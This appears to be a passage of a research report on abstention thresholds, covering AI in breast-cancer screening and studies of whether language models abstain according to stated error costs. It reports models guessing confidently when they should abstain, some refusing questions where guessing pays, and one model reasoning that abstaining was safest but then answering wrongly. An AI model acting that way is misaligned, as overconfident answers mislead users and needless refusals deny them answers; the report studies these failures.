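Doku suggests sorting labelled cases into bands by confidence and checking whether accuracy ever falls from one band to the next higher one. When the system assigned hospital records to care pathways, accuracy rose steadily over five bands, from 23% to 94%. If a higher band is less accurate than the one below it, raising the threshold may make the results worse.

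Labels often arrive late, but a team can watch the distribution of scores and the abstention rate every day. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, where its output did not affect patients' care. The run revealed a shift in the data, and the threshold needed recalibration. Scores can also stay steady when the data has changed, because a model can be just as confident about a new kind of case that it gets wrong.

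### Confident errors and full queues

Someone reviews the cases on which a system abstains, but usually not the ones it answers, so its most confident errors are also the hardest to notice. The abstention rate and the review queue can look normal while these errors go undetected.

The most direct way to count errors among the accepted answers is to review a random sample of those answers, including the ones with the highest scores. At the 5% selective risk in the ticket study, a sample of 300 routed tickets should contain about 15 errors, with a standard deviation of about 4. If reviewers find 30, the error rate has almost certainly risen. Complaints and reopened tickets also reveal errors, but only those that somebody noticed.

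An abstention rule can also send reviewers more cases than they can handle. In the ticket study, a help desk with 1,000 tickets a day would send 295 of them to people. If the staff can handle 320 and a change in the tickets raises the abstention rate to 40%, the backlog will grow by 80 tickets a day. The first signs will be a growing queue and longer waits. If reviewers work faster to keep up, they will also make more errors, so a random sample of the cases they handle should be checked separately. The average cost from the original test will not show these problems, because it was calculated with a fixed cost per review and no reviewer mistakes.

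### Evidence from breast screening

In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although few of the women screened have cancer and radiologists are in short supply. Large studies in Sweden and Germany have tested whether AI can help decide how to use radiologists' time.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Lund University notes that the AI system also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in the *Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading between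 April 2021 and December 2022.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings after a mammogram that seemed clear. The table's figures for interval cancers come from HealthDay (2026), those for sensitivity and specificity from Diagnostic Imaging (2026), and those for detection from an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The recall rates come from the review *Augmentation or erosion?* and cover only the first 80,033 women.

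| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women it cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The expert panel also reports that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, from about two readings per woman to just over one.

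The researchers designed the trial to show that AI would not make interval cancers much more common, and it succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI (about 82 interval cancers, compared with 93 without it), but this difference was not statistically significant. The increase in detection was larger, and according to the panel, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But because the AI system both allocated the readings and marked suspicious areas, the trial can't show how much each contributed to the gain.

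In screening, interval cancers correspond to confident errors that the abstention rule fails to catch. Most Swedish women have a mammogram every 18 to 24 months, so some of these errors take up to two years to appear. A screening programme that monitored only detection and recall would notice a rise in interval cancers very late.

The German study, PRAIM, used something closer to an abstaining classifier. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes an AI system that labelled scans as normal or suspicious when its confidence was high and gave no prediction on the rest. The study involved 119 radiologists at 12 sites.

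A later review, *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, gives the main results. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 463,094 women were screened, 260,739 of them with AI support. Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, a rate 17.6% higher than in the comparison group, which implies about 5.7 per 1,000 without AI. They also recalled a smaller share of women.

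PRAIM did not assign women at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. It also kept double reading, so it didn't test whether a programme could manage with fewer readings. MASAI provides stronger evidence on both detection and workload. Both studies support using an AI score to direct radiologists' attention, but at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so neither study tested letting the system clear women by itself.

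Screening programmes can also use a score to decide who gets a further test. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a study of women with negative mammograms but high AI risk scores. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. Whether the extra scans are worthwhile depends on their price and how many false alarms they cause.

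England began a much larger trial of AI-aided screening in November 2026. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

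## Whether language models follow stated error costs

In the methods described so far, a developer chooses the threshold and applies it to the model's output. With a language model, the developer can skip the threshold, write the costs into the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. This works only if the model abstains more often when errors cost more, and abstains on the questions it would probably get wrong.

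### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the usual tests encourage models to guess when they should abstain. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy however unlikely the guess is to be right. Developers who choose models and training methods by accuracy therefore select for guessing.

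The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench's 10-point scale may score "I don't know" lower (3 or 4) than an answer with factual errors (5 or 6).

They also compared two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
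| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contained only the question, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made 3.7 times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Its lower accuracy in the first comparison therefore came from abstaining rather than from being less able to answer the questions.

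Models would still need to abstain even with better training data. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a calibrated model trained only to predict text will state false facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to abstain instead of making some of these errors, but a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to train it that way.

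### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but graders usually applied them without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - L(1-p) \ge 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \ge \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

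Penalties L of 1, 3 and 9 therefore give thresholds t of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of d = 1/(1 + L) = 1 − t. Jiang's results use the same scoring.

The test can also reward abstaining, with 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. This changes only the baseline and the units, so the decisions stay the same.

In February 2026, the researchers tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt stated the threshold and the reward for abstaining. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not. The table gives average scores with a penalty of 1 for each error.

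| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models. Abstention also rose with the threshold in all but one case, though not by enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered.

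The safeguard shows how the choice of score can affect what developers adopt. With the question alone, it lowered accuracy for every model, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. With the rule stated, it raised every model's score at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

### Tests in which abstention hardly moved

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* In their framework, RiskEval, they tell a model the penalty for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100, and the model either answers with a numerical confidence or abstains. They tested ten models on GSM8K's school maths problems, GPQA Diamond's graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has very hard questions from many fields. As the penalty rose, the models barely changed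 how often they abstained or how confident they said they were. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then made the decision themselves by applying the threshold L/(1 + L) to each model's stated confidence. The table shows results for five of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + L to make them comparable across penalties. Always abstaining scores zero.

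| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 0.76 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 0.94 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Applying the threshold improved every model's score but left all of them below zero. On GPQA Diamond, it raised three of the ten models' scores slightly above zero at the same penalties. GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-Next had different faults. GPT-5-nano's decisions mostly didn't follow from its confidence. On GPQA Diamond, its average confidence was about 0.68 when the threshold was at least 0.91, and its decisions agreed with the rule less than 1% of the time. Qwen3-Next's main fault on HLE was inaccurate confidence, which was off by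 an average of 82 percentage points. About half of its decisions agreed with the rule, but only because its stated confidence was close to 1. A threshold can't correct that error without recalibration, which RiskEval did not include.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports similar behaviour in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, abstention stayed near zero as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. In one GSM8K example with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3's reasoning included the statement that "I don't know" was the safest reply to an ambiguous problem, but the model then gave a wrong number.

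Some older models failed to follow stated error costs even when they didn't need to estimate their chance of being right. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024, from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families, on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, a wrong answer lost a point and a right answer earned nothing, so answering could only hurt a model's score. The models refused 6% to 42% of GPQA questions in this condition, but they refused 93% to 99% of the time when offered a plain gamble on the same terms instead of a question.

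The models could therefore usually make the right choice when that was their only task, but not while also answering a question. Wu and colleagues split the work into three prompts, one to answer the question, one to estimate the chance of being right and one to decide whether answering was worth the risk. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, this raised the average score on GPQA from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the three steps in a single prompt gave −3.43. Separate prompts also helped two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but both still scored below zero.

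Models also refuse questions when they should guess. With 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, even a random guess among four options gains 1.25 points on average, but the models still refused some questions. Separate prompts made this worse, lowering the average score on GPQA from 0.40 to 0.36. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse when guessing gains points on average.

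### Models, prompts and tasks

These studies used different models, prompts and tasks, so their headline results aren't enough to explain why some found that models respond to the penalty and others did not. A few comparisons within and between the studies vary only, or almost only, one of these factors.

How models respond to stated error costs clearly depends on the task. Mohamadi and colleagues used the same 11 models and the same multiple-choice format for the medical questions and for GPQA. GPT-4o never abstained on the medical questions, but its abstention rate on GPQA rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100. The contrast between the exam questions and the bare gambles also suggests that the task matters. Abstaining may also be easier on SimpleQA than on maths, because SimpleQA questions mostly test whether a model has stored a fact.

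The wording of the prompt also matters. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold outright, but RiskEval stated only the points, so the model had to work out that a penalty of 10 means a threshold of 91%. Both studies tested GPT-5-mini. On SimpleQA, a plain instruction to guess cut its abstention rate from 63% to 1.5%, so it can change its behaviour greatly when told what to do. In RiskEval, it responded little to penalties that only implied what to do. The tasks differed, however, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

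The best evidence on models comes from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026), which tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It used Kalai and colleagues' wording and SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the same test. Like the frontier models, these models scored lower at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 than they would have by always abstaining. Their abstention rates did not rise detectably between those thresholds, whereas most of the frontier models' results showed a rise. Because the questions were similar and the wording was the same, differences between the models are the most likely explanation.

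All of these results should therefore be read with their dates in mind. The newest commercial model in the studies is Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025. The studies from autumn 2026 used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not show how the strongest models of that time behave.

### Abstaining often is not the same as following the threshold

Moon distinguishes three requirements for a model to benefit from following a stated threshold. The model must have the option to abstain, compare the threshold with the probability that its answer is right, and have a usable estimate of that probability. An abstention rate alone can't show whether a model meets the last two requirements.

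The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon gave them 500 factual questions with and without an extra instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table gives average abstention rates.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

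At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Someone who tested only one threshold could easily have mistaken the increase from the extra line for caution about errors.

Moon also checked individual questions. If a model's estimate of its chance of being right stays the same, it should never decline a question at a threshold of 0.5 and then answer it at 0.9. Without the extra line, the 12 versions made reversals of this kind on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%. (The stated threshold might itself change a model's estimate, which the test can't rule out.)

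With the extra line, reversals were rare, so the flat abstention rate could reflect consistent estimates that almost every answer was probably wrong. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, but it got 32% of those right when told to answer everything. Giving each of them less than a 50% chance of being right would be consistent with the rule, but it would lose those correct answers.

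To test directly whether models compare a probability with the threshold, Moon showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 0.7, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 but withhold it at 0.9. If it is 0.95, the model should give the answer at both thresholds. Moon measured how much the model's probability of giving the answer fell between the two thresholds when the right action changed, and subtracted the fall when it stayed the same. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where a model that ignores the threshold scores 0 and one that follows the rule exactly scores 1.

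Two larger models did much better on this measure. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But when they judged their own answers with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 points for Phi-4. This resembles the gap Wu and colleagues found between gambles and questions.

Moon also tested whether the models abstained on the right questions, by comparing their choices with P(True), a score obtained by asking a model whether its own answer is correct. At equal coverage, the models withheld more correct answers than P(True) would have, but the size and sometimes the direction of the difference depended on the model and on how Moon treated answers that changed between prompts. Counting only explicit refusals would also change the result, because the grader inferred some abstentions from vague replies.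 The model declared an abstention in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies, and the grader inferred one from the later text in another 7.7%.

A good score also doesn't show that a model is following the stated error costs. At a threshold of 0.75, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters scored well above what it would have scored by always abstaining, but its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold, from 40% at 0.5 to 37% at 0.9.

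### Training with a penalty for errors

If prompts aren't enough, a developer can penalise wrong answers during training. Reinforcement learning for maths and code usually rewards a right answer and gives nothing for a wrong one, so a model never loses reward by guessing. In Reinforced Hesitation, Mohamadi and colleagues reward a right answer with 1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −L. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each value of L and tested the copies on 2,538 hard competition problems from the MATH dataset. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

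| Training penalty | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 0.77 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Training with a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by less than one percentage point. Of these copies, the one trained with a penalty of 10 performs best when the penalty for an error is 10 and worst when it is 1, so a developer has to know the penalty before training. Too high a penalty can also make a model abstain on everything, as a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 did in an experiment with logic puzzles.

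The researchers compared these copies with a model trained to state calibrated confidence, applying the threshold L/(1 + L) to that confidence outside the model. The two approaches scored about the same when errors carried no penalty, but at a penalty of 10 Reinforced Hesitation scored 18.6 points higher per 100 questions. Part of that lead comes from a badly placed cutoff. At the theoretical threshold of 0.91, the confidence model got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong, scoring 16.7 points per 100 questions. At 0.83 it got 80.9% right and 5.8% wrong, scoring about 23. Choosing the cutoff on held-out data, as Sheng and Ling did for decision trees, might have cut the lead by about a third, to roughly 12 points.

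A single model that adjusts to whatever penalty the prompt states would be more convenient than separate copies trained for different penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model while varying the stated penalty between 0 and 10. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separate copies. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the values used, did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties.

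Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out one reason this kind of training is hard. The algorithm samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the average of the others. With a threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one −t, so the difference is always 1. If every sampled response is an answer, the threshold cancels out, and the model learns nothing about when to abstain. With Mohamadi and colleagues' rewards, a larger penalty strengthens the preference for right answers, but the model still needs some sampled abstentions to learn when abstaining is better.

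Learned abstention can also be fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. After training at four thresholds, it correctly answered more questions at lower thresholds, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But in both versions, adding the irrelevant instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question at 0.75 raised the share answered to about 93%.

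### Selecting answers outside the model

Terven and colleagues compared training Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, with leaving it unchanged and filtering its answers. Their filter, which they call a selector, is a second version of the model, trained on 8,000 examples to predict whether an answer is right. After calibration on 500 separate questions, the system shows an answer only if the estimated chance that it is right is above the threshold. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google.

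| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA error rate | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides, with the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning methods | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

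On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than calibrated P(True) and had a lower error rate. The reduction in error rate came mostly at a threshold of 0.65, where both methods answered about 40% of questions, with error rates of 16.2% for the selector and 23.0% for P(True). The increase in questions answered came mostly at 0.85, where P(True) answered only two of the 2,000 questions, while the selector answered 21% with an error rate of 11.3%. Refitting the P(True) scores with the selector's training labels made almost no difference, so the gain came from a better ranking, not from more calibration data.

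The reinforcement-learning results varied too much between training runs to show that any of the tested changes helped. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the trained models' coverage by only about 2 percentage points, whether or not the reward during training had depended on the threshold.

On NQ-Open, the selector did worse than always abstaining. At a threshold of 0.65, at most 35% of its answers should have been wrong, but 46% were. Some of this is due to strict grading, which accepted only answers that matched a reference list. In a partial review, a person with help from ChatGPT found that 40 responses marked wrong across the two datasets were right. Correcting the reviewed answers raised the NQ-Open score to −0.004, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. The selector may therefore be about as good as always abstaining on NQ-Open, but the results don't show a benefit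 from using it there.

Moon found the same weakness in a simpler filter based on recalibrated P(True). When the calibration questions came from the same source as the test questions, the filter answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. It clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at 0.5, but had little or no advantage at the higher thresholds. When Moon calibrated the filter on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, it scored worse at 0.75 than always abstaining would have. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the filter to TriviaQA made it too cautious, which hurt its score less.

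### Where to put the threshold

For most uses, the threshold should be applied by a filter outside the model. Raising the threshold can't make a filter let more answers through, whereas the small models in Moon's tests answered more questions when their stated threshold rose. A developer can also change the costs without retraining, and a stray instruction in the prompt can't change the filter's rule, though it may change the answers or their scores. The filter needs an extra scoring step for each answer and a set of labelled questions like the ones users will ask. That set need not be huge. With OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, Moon's filter did worse than always abstaining when calibrated on 100 labelled questions and slightly better with 200.

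Training a model to decide whether to answer or abstain makes more sense when the penalty for errors is high and stable and a program can check the answers, as in maths. Reinforced Hesitation's results at a penalty of 10 suggest that a model trained for that penalty can do better than one that only reports its confidence. Abstaining before writing out an answer can also save computation, as can rules for stopping during reasoning. However, until one model can reliably adjust to many penalties, each new penalty may require another training run.

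Stating the penalty in the prompt is still worth trying, because it takes almost no effort and helped all four frontier models at a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold themselves, so a developer would normally have to add it. Before relying on the prompt, the developer should run the same questions at a low and a high penalty, and check that the model abstains more at the high one and that its score at each penalty is higher than it would get by never answering.
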